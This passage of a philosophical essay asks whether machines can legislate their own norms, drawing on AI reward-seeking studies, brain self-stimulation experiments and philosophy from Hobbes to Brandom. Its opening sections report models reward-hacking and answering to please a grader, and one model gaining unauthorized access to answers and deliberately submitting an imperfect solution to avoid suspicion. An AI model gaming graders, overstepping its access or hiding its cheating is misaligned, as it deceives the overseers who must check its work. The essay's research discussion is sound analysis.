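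Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained separate models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its programming style by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

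In one example from the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray information in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The late version of o3 answered "4". This comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, but the definition requires an agent to make such choices reliably, and this is a single example chosen because it was striking.

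The results count against the strong claim that reinforcement learning leaves a system indifferent to its score, but they don't refute Turner's account of how reward works. A model can learn to cheat as a narrow habit without considering reward, and a model that seeks reward may behave well because it expects the grader to approve. The results also don't show whether o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks approval only to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification.

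Since these versions had no safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But later training didn't reliably stop the model from reasoning about how it was scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that such reasoning fell between the late version and the released model from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in one test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. They warn that the larger drop might mean only that the model had stopped writing these thoughts down.

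### Standards set by others

Even if the late version of o3 valued the grader's approval above everything else, it would not have been setting its own norms, because the researchers could change its behavior by changing its beliefs about what someone else rewarded. Its standard would not have been trivial either, because it could fail to meet it by misjudging what the grader would approve.

In the other cases, people also set the standards, and the systems found ways to get credit without meeting them. Because those standards still applied, Lenat could call H59's success a bug and METR could count the cheating attempts as failures. The cases therefore show only that the scoring did not accurately measure whether the standards were met.

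Attempts to hide cheating support this reading. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score because it expected people to apply their own standard. If that standard had been trivial, the model would have had no reason to hide the cheating.

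These cases do not show that machines cannot set their own norms. Most of the systems controlled only the evidence that they had met the standard, not the standard itself. The models in Anthropic's 2024 study could rewrite a reward program but almost never did. The cheating also has several possible explanations. A system might want a high score, it might be following a habit, or it might have rejected the test by some standard of its own. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know whether the system held itself to any standard when it believed nobody was scoring it, and whether it changed its conduct after falling short of that standard.

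## Animals and people who can stimulate their own reward

Steps 5 and 6 of the argument are that self-legislation needs a fixed stake and that organisms have one because they can die. If this stake were enough to keep a creature's standards from collapsing, mortal creatures wouldn't wirehead, since an animal that neglected everything except its reward would soon die. Researchers have been able to test this since the 1950s by giving rats, and occasionally people, control over electrodes in their own brains.

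### The first self-stimulation experiments

James Olds and Peter Milner were studying a part of the rat brain involved in sleep at McGill University when one of their electrodes missed its target. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. In a 1956 article, partly reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that the researchers first attributed this to curiosity. They then found that they could lead the rat almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

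Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a large lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours a day and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The researchers divided each period into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, gives figures for 15 rats, including these:

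| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies near the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. Rats with electrodes there pressed the lever in most intervals while the current was on and in few once it was off. Rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the current was unpleasant. Most sites had only one or two rats, so the table is better evidence that location matters than of the exact effect at any one site.

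Later experiments covered more of the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes an attempt to sample the brain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of the sites, avoided it at 11, and showed neither response at the other 29. The fastest rats pressed about 7,000 times an hour, while those with electrodes at the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times.

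The sites also differed in how long the rats kept pressing. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode seems to have become satiated, since it pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day and still only 1,000 times when it had all 24.

Self-stimulation is closest to input tampering. The current produces a reward signal without the food or mate that would normally produce it, and the rat doesn't change what its brain treats as rewarding. These experiments can therefore show whether an animal will risk losing a great deal for a reward it can produce directly, but they can't test step 2's claim that an agent would choose a trivial standard.

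### Stimulation against food and water

In an early experiment, Olds placed a rat that hadn't eaten for 24 hours in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms, and stimulated its brain when it got halfway down one of them. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

*The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) reviews two 1965 studies that reported what became known as self-starvation. In one, Spies found that rats with rewarding electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation over food even after long deprivation, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. In the other, Routtenberg and Lindy found self-starvation in rats that could respond freely instead of making one choice at a time. They suggested that stimulation might suppress eating by making the rats more active and changing their temperature and glucose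 levels. If so, the rats may no longer have wanted the food they gave up.

Rossi and Stutz tested this with 16 rats. For half an hour a day, each rat could press a lever for water. On four of those days, it could also press a lever on the opposite wall for stimulation. The researchers recorded the timing of each rat's stimulation on tape. They then disconnected the stimulation lever and played the tape back, so the rat received the same pattern of stimulation without pressing the lever. They later repeated the experiment with food.

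When they could stimulate themselves, eight of the 16 rats almost completely neglected both water and food. The other eight kept pressing for both. When a tape delivered the current instead, even the rats that had deprived themselves went on eating and drinking, so stimulation had not eliminated their hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz conclude that stimulation was the stronger reward.

The split between the two groups closely matched the position of the electrodes. Seven of the eight self-depriving rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one where the pathway's fibers converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The self-depriving rats had also pressed faster for stimulation before the competition began, so Rossi and Stutz couldn't separate the effect of electrode position from that of a stronger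 reward.

### Human cases

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but she discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst stage she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to try to strengthen the current, and she kept stimulating herself despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm.

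At times she also begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her pleas for limits, which have no parallel in the rat experiments, suggest that she judged her own conduct by something other than the sensations it gave her.

Portenoy and colleagues say that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. A single case can establish that potential, but not how common such addiction is. It also can't separate the effects of the current from those of the patient's years of pain or her circumstances. Doctors are also more likely to publish a dramatic case than an uneventful one.

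Other human reports are hard to compare with hers. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation he could produce by switching his implant on and off. In 1964 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients after stimulation of the septal region. But *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes disagreement about whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more.

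### Wanting and liking

That disagreement also affects how to interpret the rats' self-stimulation. Many writers have called the sites that rats stimulate "pleasure centers", assuming that an animal works hard for something because it enjoys it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward and its cues on behavior, from "liking", the enjoyment of the reward when it comes.

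Experiments on rats suggest that the brain chemical dopamine makes animals pursue rewards but does not produce the pleasure of getting them. Most researchers at the time thought it produced the pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can use these reactions to judge whether a rat likes a taste. Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more.

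Studies of people support the same conclusion. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a drug that raises dopamine levels doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure, and the dopamine released by amphetamine is a better predictor of how much they want more of the drug than of how much they like it.

Liking also seems to depend on much smaller areas than wanting. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments in which rats received injections of an opioid drug in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. The injections tripled the rats' liking for sugar at only one spot of about one cubic millimeter, but injections throughout the surrounding area made them eat two to eight times as much. Electrodes may act differently from injections, but the result is a reason to doubt that a site must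 produce pleasure because an animal works to stimulate it.

The rats' behavior supports that doubt. *Seeking motivation and reward* points out that the stimulation animals will work for also makes them sniff and explore. Olds saw this in the 1950s. After its first shock at one of the most effective sites, a rat sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. It acted as though it were looking for something, whereas an animal enjoying intense pleasure might be expected to settle down.

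Not everyone accepts such a sharp division between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the separation "apparent". It defends Rolls's theory that genes specify a reward once, and that this specification explains both why an animal works for the reward and what it feels on receiving it. Robinson and Berridge believe that the field has mostly abandoned the idea that dopamine causes pleasure, though they are not neutral on the question.

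If wanting can occur without liking, a self-stimulating rat is a poor model of the hedonistic agent, which gives itself a perfect score by its only measure, pleasure. The rat may be working hard for something it barely enjoys, and so not doing well even by that measure. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users chose between a very low dose and a salt solution. The users said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Behavior alone is therefore weak evidence of the standard a creature holds.

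### Addiction, costs and alternatives

Even the most determined rats stopped stimulating themselves when it became too painful or no longer worked. In another of Olds's experiments, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to do so three more times at a second lever. Olds increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. In one test, after Olds turned off the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

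*Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* says that self-stimulation has many of the features of work for natural rewards. Researchers use it to study how animals take account of a reward's strength and the work needed to get it, which would be impossible if the electrical current overrode everything else. Unlike a meal, which reduces the appetite for more food, stimulation of the hypothalamus can remain just as attractive after thousands of lever presses.

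Drug addiction provides broader evidence of how people respond to a powerful artificial reward. Robinson and Berridge report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. These figures show that access doesn't usually lead to lasting collapse. They don't prove that rising costs or better alternatives made people stop, since many may never have become strongly addicted.

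According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use can make the dopamine system of a vulnerable minority overreact to drugs and their cues for months or years. These people may feel intense urges despite terrible consequences and a sincere wish to quit. Because the urges come in bursts, someone might resist at one moment and give in at the next. This would fit the woman who asked for limits on her stimulator and then demanded it back, although her case involved an electrode rather than a drug.

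### A stake is not enough to prevent wireheading

A fixed stake doesn't prevent wireheading. Rossi and Stutz's eight self-depriving rats had such a stake, because they needed food and water to live whatever they valued. The daily sessions were their only chance to eat, yet for four days they spent them almost entirely on stimulation.

The rats might have gone back to food as they grew hungrier if the competition had lasted longer than four days. But Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as self-depriving only if its pressing for food or water stayed low every day and didn't increase over the four days, so these rats showed no sign of recovery.

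A better objection is that the rats probably didn't understand what they were risking. The reward-seeker with a delusion box protects its code because it can foresee that losing the code will end its reward. A rat may feel hungry without knowing that it could starve. Perhaps having something to lose protects only creatures that can anticipate losing it. Human addiction suggests that foresight helps but isn't always enough. Many people do stop, but some know what they are losing, want to quit, and continue.

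These cases count against the idea that a stake is enough to keep a creature's conduct from collapsing. They don't refute step 5, which says only that self-legislation needs a stake.

### Norms that apply and norms that guide

The rats still differ from the chess player that has replaced its goal with "return 1". A rat that ignores food loses weight however much current it receives. It is failing to do what it needs to do to stay alive, and its reward signal can't change that. If "return 1" is the chess player's only standard, nothing it did would count as failing.

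But the chess player also fails by a measure it can't alter, because it now plays terrible chess, and its designers can see this and complain. If the rat is a special case, it must be because its failure has consequences for the rat itself, and not simply because someone could judge it by an outside measure. Playing bad chess need not have any consequences for the chess player. The enactive account of living things is an attempt to build a theory of where norms come from on this difference. Without some such theory, a biologist could fully describe the rat's weight loss without settling whether the rat ought to have eaten.

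Suppose the need for food does set a norm for the rat. That norm can apply to the rat without guiding it. A norm applies to a creature if the creature's conduct can meet or violate it, and guides the creature if it affects what the creature does. For example, a speed limit applies to a driver who hasn't seen the sign, but it guides only a driver who slows down because of it.

Rossi and Stutz's rats needed food throughout the experiment. Hunger normally led them to eat, and it did so again once the stimulation lever stopped working. While food competed with stimulation, however, the need for food almost stopped guiding the behavior of eight rats. Hunger usually keeps an animal's behavior close to what its body needs, but the need stays the same when something else takes over the behavior.

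An agent can also be guided in a stronger sense, by recognizing when it is doing badly. Hunger moves a rat to eat, but the rat needn't think it is doing badly when it doesn't eat. The woman with the implant seems to have recognized that she was failing and tried to correct it. A hedonistic agent would never ask anyone to take its lever away, because it expects to be satisfied with whatever it does. Her request seems to fit a realistic agent better, since such an agent judges its future conduct by its present values.

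A skeptic could say that the woman just had different desires at different times, and one patient can't settle the matter. Even if the skeptic is wrong, a norm can guide someone who didn't set it for herself. The woman presumably didn't invent the idea that she should look after her family, though she may have made it her own by acknowledging it. The rats neither chose nor acknowledged their need for food, so they had even less to do with their norm. A fixed stake, such as the need for food, could at most explain why some norm applies to a creature. Self-legislation also requires the creature to take part in setting the norm and to be able to follow it.

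### What natural selection explains

Animals with implanted electrodes may be an unfair test of whether having a stake protects against wireheading, because animals outside the laboratory seldom find a way to reward themselves directly. Evolution may be the reason. In an essay he describes as speculative, Tomasik (2014) argues that animals that prefer artificial rewards to food and sex leave fewer offspring. If a drug is common enough in their environment, selection will eventually favor those that don't find it very rewarding.

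Tomasik suggests that selection also favors boredom and diminishing returns, because without them an animal might exploit a single source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Most animals are also too limited to work out how to fake their rewards. People understand more, but they can't make themselves believe something pleasant just by willing it. Because they care about their children, their friends or the truth, they may also refuse a machine that would make them perfectly happy but do nothing for any of these.

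Olds's results partly fit this explanation. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down when they had a whole day to press the lever, while those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted. The hypothalamus group behaved much as Tomasik expects an animal without boredom to behave, perhaps because the current bypassed whatever normally makes a reward lose its appeal. None of the rats' ancestors had faced such a lever, so natural selection could not have adapted them to it.

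Mortality is important in this explanation, but not in the way step 5 seems to require. Over many generations, death and failure to reproduce remove easily captured reward systems from a population, even if no individual fears death or understands what it has to lose. This selection resembles the outer learning process that discards unhelpful reward functions, except that no designer chose the measure of success. It is also harder to game than the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection process, which favored high scores even if they were false, because an animal can't leave more descendants merely by receiving the signals that normally accompany mating.

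Selection does not determine how a particular individual will behave when it meets a new source of reward. Robinson and Berridge note that susceptibility to drugs varies with genes, sex, hormones, earlier stress and the setting in which someone takes them. A species can be well protected on average while some of its members are not. If a person does resist, the history of the species may explain why she can, but it doesn't show whether she resisted because she found the drug unrewarding, feared the consequences, or held herself to a standard that taking it would violate.

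## Whether anyone can be bound by a rule they are free to cancel

Someone who refuses a drug because taking it would violate her own standard may be free to drop that standard. If she is, it is hard to see what the standard adds to her wish to refuse. Philosophers have argued about this problem for centuries. Their arguments bear on step 3, the claim that a trivial standard is not a norm, and on step 4, the claim that an unlimited power to revise one's standards destroys self-legislation.

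### Hobbes's sovereign

In part 2 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state. He can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes thinks that someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. The same holds for commitments to oneself: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Long custom does not bind the sovereign either, because a custom counts as law only while his silence shows that he consents to it.

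In an earlier chapter, however, Hobbes describes the sovereign as God's subject, who must observe the laws of nature. The sovereign cannot repeal those laws, so the argument applies only to rules that their maker can cancel.

In *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law* (1996), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen contrasts this argument with an opposite one, which says that if you make a law, you have willed it, so you cannot deny that it binds you without contradicting your own will. Cohen finds both arguments in *Leviathan*. Since they draw contradictory conclusions from the same premise, at least one must be invalid.

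Cohen argues, against Hobbes, that a law I could repeal still binds me until I repeal it. If a king bans everyone from hunting in a forest and then hunts there himself, he has broken the law, even if he could have repealed it that morning. Muñoz, who defends Cohen's reply in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, compares such a law to a locked door that would unlock itself if anyone tried the handle. But Cohen grants that the power to repeal the law matters, because it means the king cannot complain of being unfree.

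A rule that an agent can cancel is therefore still a norm while it lasts, because the agent can violate it. The trivial standard is different because nothing could violate it, even while it was in force.

### Kant on autonomy and duties to oneself

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant applied the word "autonomy" to the will. The Greeks had used it mainly of cities with their own laws. *Kant's Legacy*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definition of an autonomous will as "a law to itself (independently of any property of the objects of volition)". Such a will does not take its law from something it happens to want. A shopkeeper who is honest only to keep his customers is not acting autonomously, because his rule depends on his wanting them.

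Kant connects autonomy with a requirement to act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that one could also will as universal law. Onora O'Neill, in a commentary on the *Groundwork*, calls his argument "compressed, indeed sketchy". If the argument succeeds, an autonomous agent can't give herself just any law. For example, she can't permit herself to lie while relying on everyone else to tell the truth.

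Most commentators take Kant to mean that we also give ourselves the basic moral law, the principle behind this requirement. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, point out that if an act of will gave the law its force, a second act could abolish it. They argue that Kant never claimed we give ourselves this law. On their reading, he asks us to act "as if" we were making particular moral laws, such as the law against lying, while the basic principle belongs to reason itself and has no author. If they are right, Kantian autonomy depends on that principle and never included the power to cancel it.

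In discussing duties to oneself in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant considered the objection that someone who imposes a duty on themselves could always release themselves from it, so the duty would bind no one. He could not give up duties to oneself, because he thought that without them there would be no duties at all. He replied that we can regard a person both as a natural being with inclinations and as a free, rational being, and that the rational being binds the natural one. But this reply works only if the rational being, who makes the law, has no power to release the natural one from it.

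Kang (강, 2025) traces this "release objection" from Kant to the American philosopher Marcus Singer, who gave it its modern form in 1959. As Muñoz sets it out, Singer's argument has three premises:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Anyone who has such a right can give it up and release the other person.
3. No one can release himself from an obligation.

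If I have a duty to myself, the first two premises imply that I can release myself from it, and the third implies that I can't. Singer concluded that the idea of such a duty, taken literally, "involves a contradiction" (quoted in Wick 1960, *More About Duties to Oneself*). He thought that people who speak of what they owe themselves are appealing to self-interest in the language of duty.

Some philosophers avoid this problem by saying that so-called duties to oneself concern oneself but are owed to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of a lifeguard who swims laps to stay fit. If she owes this to the swimmers, she can't excuse herself from it, but then it isn't a duty to herself.

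Others argue that people can't always waive their rights against themselves. According to Paul Schofield, someone who harms her future self can't get that self's consent, because she can't yet see things from its perspective. Muñoz objects that this would forbid sensible sacrifices, since a patient would wrong herself by agreeing to have her wisdom teeth removed, even to spare herself worse pain later.

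### Duties without reasons

Muñoz rejects the third premise instead. He expresses Hobbes's principle in deontic logic, which studies permission and obligation:

◊◊p → ◊p

Here ◊ means "it is permissible that", so under the formula, whatever it is permissible to make permissible is already permissible. Muñoz imagines a law against baking birthday cakes that lets anyone petition for an exemption. Baking one is legal with an exemption but illegal without it. Hobbes's principle is therefore not a truth of logic, and a person can be under a duty until she releases herself.

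This rescue has a serious drawback, however, because Muñoz also argues that a duty I can waive at will gives me no reason to comply. Suppose I promise to drive you home from the airport, and I know you would gladly let me off. I have a reason not to abandon you without asking, but the promise gives me no reason to drive rather than call you and be released. The underlying principle is that a reason against doing something can't depend for its force on my not doing it. A waivable duty to myself doesn't meet this condition, because when I decide to act against it, I consent to doing so, and my consent cancels the duty.

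Muñoz considers this harmless, since duties to accommodating friends have the same feature, but it is more serious for self-legislation. In the terms used for the rats, a norm that its subject can waive at will applies to her but can't guide her, at least not by giving her a reason to do anything she would rather not do. Step 4 is stronger than Cohen's reply to Hobbes suggests, because an unlimited power to cancel norms makes them useless for governing oneself even if it doesn't abolish them.

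One remedy is to limit what counts as a release. Kanygina (2018) argues that our power to release other people at will doesn't show that we can release ourselves in the same way. *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) adds that a release from a duty to oneself has no effect unless it is autonomous. On that view, the woman with the thalamic electrode might not have cancelled any duty to herself when she demanded her stimulator back, if she did so only because of a craving. But this remedy requires a standard for releases that she can't waive. Otherwise, the craving could lead her to waive the standard first and then the duty.

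### A king without a country

In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard imagines a self without any such limit, one that wants to be absolutely its own master and to make itself into whatever it chooses. He calls it a king without a country, because rebellion against its rule is legitimate at any moment. It may spend years building a character and then, just as the work seems complete, dissolve everything on a whim. In a journal entry, he compares Kant's self-given law to the blows Sancho Panza gives himself in *Don Quixote*. His remedy was an authority outside the self, which for him was God.

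Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) identifies a different problem, which would remain even if the king could never repeal a law. A man decides to write "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, but he has no way to check whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that in such a case we can't talk about "right". The diarist may be determined to follow his rule forever, but he can't distinguish following it from thinking he is following it.

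Someone who resolves to be kind and then counts everything she does as kind is in much the same position. She has kept the wording of her rule but made it trivial to satisfy. Hobbes warned that someone who can twist the meaning of a law "becomes the Legislator". The power to interpret a norm can therefore include a hidden power to revise it. To limit that power, something must prevent the agent from cancelling her rule at will, including by reinterpreting it.

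Self-legislation requires a rule that the agent isn't free to cancel and that is also the agent's own. A prison's rules meet only the first condition for a prisoner. Philosophers have proposed several constraints that might meet both, and Korsgaard developed hers partly through a dispute with Cohen.

### Cohen's challenge to Korsgaard

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, bases obligation on the structure of human reflection. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle, and Korsgaard argues that it must be their own, since they would have no reason to accept one imposed from outside. They find their principles in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother or citizen. An obligation arises when an act would threaten such an identity.

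Cohen's commentary, published with the lectures in 1996, raises the problem of the sovereign as an objection to this account. Kant could answer Hobbes because his lawgiver is reason, which can't decide to legislate something else. Korsgaard's lawgiver is a person with a particular identity, and people can change their identities. Cohen holds that "it is reason as such that is sovereign over us", and that without reason's authority a law would be unstable.

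Cohen also doubts that identity can support the obligations Korsgaard wants. He imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor, and whose identity requires him to do something terrible. On her account, the Mafioso seems to have a genuine obligation to do it. People may also commit ordinary wrongs without threatening their identities. In a passage Downing quotes, Cohen says he would still be himself if he gave nothing to help dying people far away, though he wouldn't feel very good about it.

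In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, another commentator, Nagel (1996), asks why a reflective person has to decide based on reasons, which imply something general. In her *Reply* (1996), Korsgaard takes up universal law first, and her answer also responds to the charge that she leaves the lawgiver free to repeal any law.

She argues that to will something, I must be able to distinguish choosing it from merely being moved by a desire. When I choose, I act on a principle I take to hold in other cases like this one. If I dropped each principle as soon as a new impulse arrived, I would have no will, only a series of impulses. I can change my mind, but I need a reason. If I cancelled a principle for no reason, I would not be exercising my authority, because nothing would distinguish me from my impulses.

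Korsgaard concedes that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense. But she says reflection has its own rule, which is never to stop until one reaches an answer that leaves no further question to ask. If the Mafioso followed it, he would discover that he should give up his identity. This reply answers the charge that any identity will do. But it shifts the authority from identities, which people can change, to the rules of reflection, which they can't, and that is close to Cohen's view that reason is sovereign.

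### Principles that acting requires

Korsgaard claims that some principles are conditions of acting at all. An agent can't cancel these at will, because deciding to cancel them would be an act and would already depend on them. They are the agent's own in the sense that nobody else imposes them, but they are the same for every agent and no one chose them.

The best-known objection comes from David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if acting requires following certain principles, someone could still ask why she should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a creature much like an agent that doesn't follow them. A defender can reply that asking for a reason is already a way of acting. Enoch argues that it doesn't follow from our being unable to escape agency that its principles have authority, since a player who can't leave a chess game may still have no reason to try to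 win it.

A more damaging objection to step 4 is that the principles may demand too little. Korsgaard's argument rules out acting on one impulse after another, but it allows the rule "I will do whatever I most want to do", which is perfectly general. If people always do what they most want, no act could violate this rule, so it is a trivial standard. Requiring a universal principle therefore can't exclude trivial standards by itself.

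Korsgaard also argues that people can give up any one of their particular identities, but not all of them, because they would then have no reasons left. In valuing these identities, she says, they also value themselves as rational beings who need reasons, which commits them to the moral law. O'Shea replies in *A Law of One's Own* that this shows we must treat some identities as sources of reasons, but not which ones. Within the limits of morality, a person choosing between being a musician and a monk would have little to guide her beyond consistency and her own endorsement.

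O'Shea raises this as a dilemma for anyone who says that all norms are self-legislated. If reasons already settle which norms to adopt, legislating them is redundant, and if nothing does, it is arbitrary. Sharon Street, who follows Hume more than Kant, accepts the second alternative. She requires only that an agent's judgments be consistent, so an agent cannot commit herself both to maximizing profit and to forgoing it when working conditions are unsafe. But a trivial standard is consistent with everything, so this requirement does not rule it out. Korsgaard's constraint is hard to cancel, but it leaves open most of the choices that give a person norms of her own.

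### What we cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt looks for the limit in the individual's own will. *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) discusses Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was presumably physically able to give in to the church. Frankfurt suggests that Luther couldn't bring himself to do it, because of what he cared about, and that he didn't want to be able to. Frankfurt calls this constraint "volitional necessity".

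Frankfurt also denies that such necessity reduces a person's autonomy. He argues elsewhere that the idea of self-direction cannot apply unless people choose within restrictions they can't escape merely by choosing to. Someone who could change every preference at will would have no settled preference for deciding which changes to make.

An agent can't cancel this kind of constraint at will. A parent may gradually stop loving a child, but not by deciding to. Frankfurt also has a better claim than Korsgaard to call the constraint the agent's own, because it belongs to that agent in particular and she endorses it. Endorsement separates caring from compulsion. The woman with the electrode could hardly resist her urges, but she begged for protection from them, so by Frankfurt's criterion they did not express what she most cared about.

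Volitional necessity can provide a norm because it can leave room for failure. If Luther truly couldn't recant, he couldn't fail by recanting, but Frankfurt's parent, who can't stop caring about her child, can still forget to collect the child from school. The constraint also passes Wittgenstein's test in such cases, because what is good for the child doesn't depend on what the parent thinks is good.

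An inability to stop caring is only a fact about someone's psychology. It explains why she doesn't revise her standard, but not why she would be wrong to revise it if she could. A man raised in a cult might be unable to stop caring about its leader, and might wholeheartedly endorse his own devotion. Frankfurt is willing to accept much of this, since he thinks caring about something is enough to make it important to a person. O'Shea complains that Street's theory makes practical reason depend on what we happen to care about, and the complaint applies to Frankfurt too. On Frankfurt's view, agents can fall short of their standards, but their deepest standards can't be mistaken as long as they hold them wholeheartedly.

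### Commitments that others enforce

Hegel's followers have usually blamed the problem on Kant's picture of an individual who legislates alone. Kleingeld and Willaschek quote Terry Pinkard's version of what these critics call the "Kantian paradox": if I need a reason to impose a principle on myself, that reason isn't self-imposed, but the principle was supposed to bind me only because I imposed it.

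Robert Brandom's *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism* (1999) argues that binding myself takes other people as well as me. I decide whether to undertake a commitment, but I don't decide what it requires. If I freely assert that a coin is copper, I am committed to its conducting electricity, whether or not I know that copper does, and others can hold me to it. Drawing on a remark of Wittgenstein's, Brandom argues that if I decided both whether I was committed and what would count as keeping the commitment, whatever seemed right to me would be right, and I would not have bound myself to anything.

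He illustrates the point with someone who wants to be a good chess player. She can choose whose recognition counts, but those people then decide whether to recognize her. If she recognizes anyone who knows the legal moves as a good player, she will easily earn the same recognition in return. If she recognizes only grandmasters, she may never earn it.

This constraint is the agent's own because she undertook it, but she can't cancel it on her own because others keep the record of what she undertook. Brandom's proposal gives the agent the widest choice of norms of any considered here, while still letting her be wrong about whether she has met them.

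But the example also shows that someone who can choose her judges can escape the constraint by choosing lenient ones and replacing them when they become strict. Muñoz's friend at the airport is a lenient judge, and the promise loses its force because he is willing to let the driver off. The constraint holds only if the other people are not too accommodating and the agent is unable or unwilling to leave them.

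A deeper objection concerns what binds the community. If the players as a group decide what counts as good chess, then whatever seems right to them is right, and Wittgenstein's and Hobbes's problems now apply to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* describes Rousseau's view that a citizen can owe duties to the sovereign people because he is only a part of it, while the people as a whole can owe nothing to itself. A community that is the final judge of its own norms is in the same position as Rousseau's sovereign.

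Brandom responds that no community's judgment is final. Each person distinguishes what others accept from what is correct, and later judges can find that earlier ones were mistaken, so no group can make itself infallible by decree. It is less clear whether this explains how everyone could be wrong at once, because each correction is itself a judgment that someone else may correct.

### Self-legislation under limits

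None of these philosophers thinks an agent governs herself by being able to revise everything. Kant's lawgiver can't abolish the principle of reason, Korsgaard's can't cancel the conditions of action, Frankfurt's can't decide to stop caring, and Brandom's can't release herself from what others hold her to. Kierkegaard's king comes closest to having unlimited power to revise, and Kierkegaard presents him as an example of despair. A version of step 4 is therefore sound, but self-legislation never meant having that power. People need a limit on revision as much as machines would, so the need for one can't show that machines are incapable of setting their own norms.

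The limit must also be the agent's own, which is the harder condition to satisfy. O'Shea proposes a modest sense of ownership, which has a precedent in the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff. Wolff thought that a reasonable person who understands why the law of nature is binding "is a law unto himself", even though that person didn't make the law. On O'Shea's account, people make such a law their own by grasping the reasons for it and bringing their character and feelings into line with it. They can't cancel the law, because its authority never depended on them. This fits the way people usually acquire norms, but it gives up the idea that an agent is the source of her norms.

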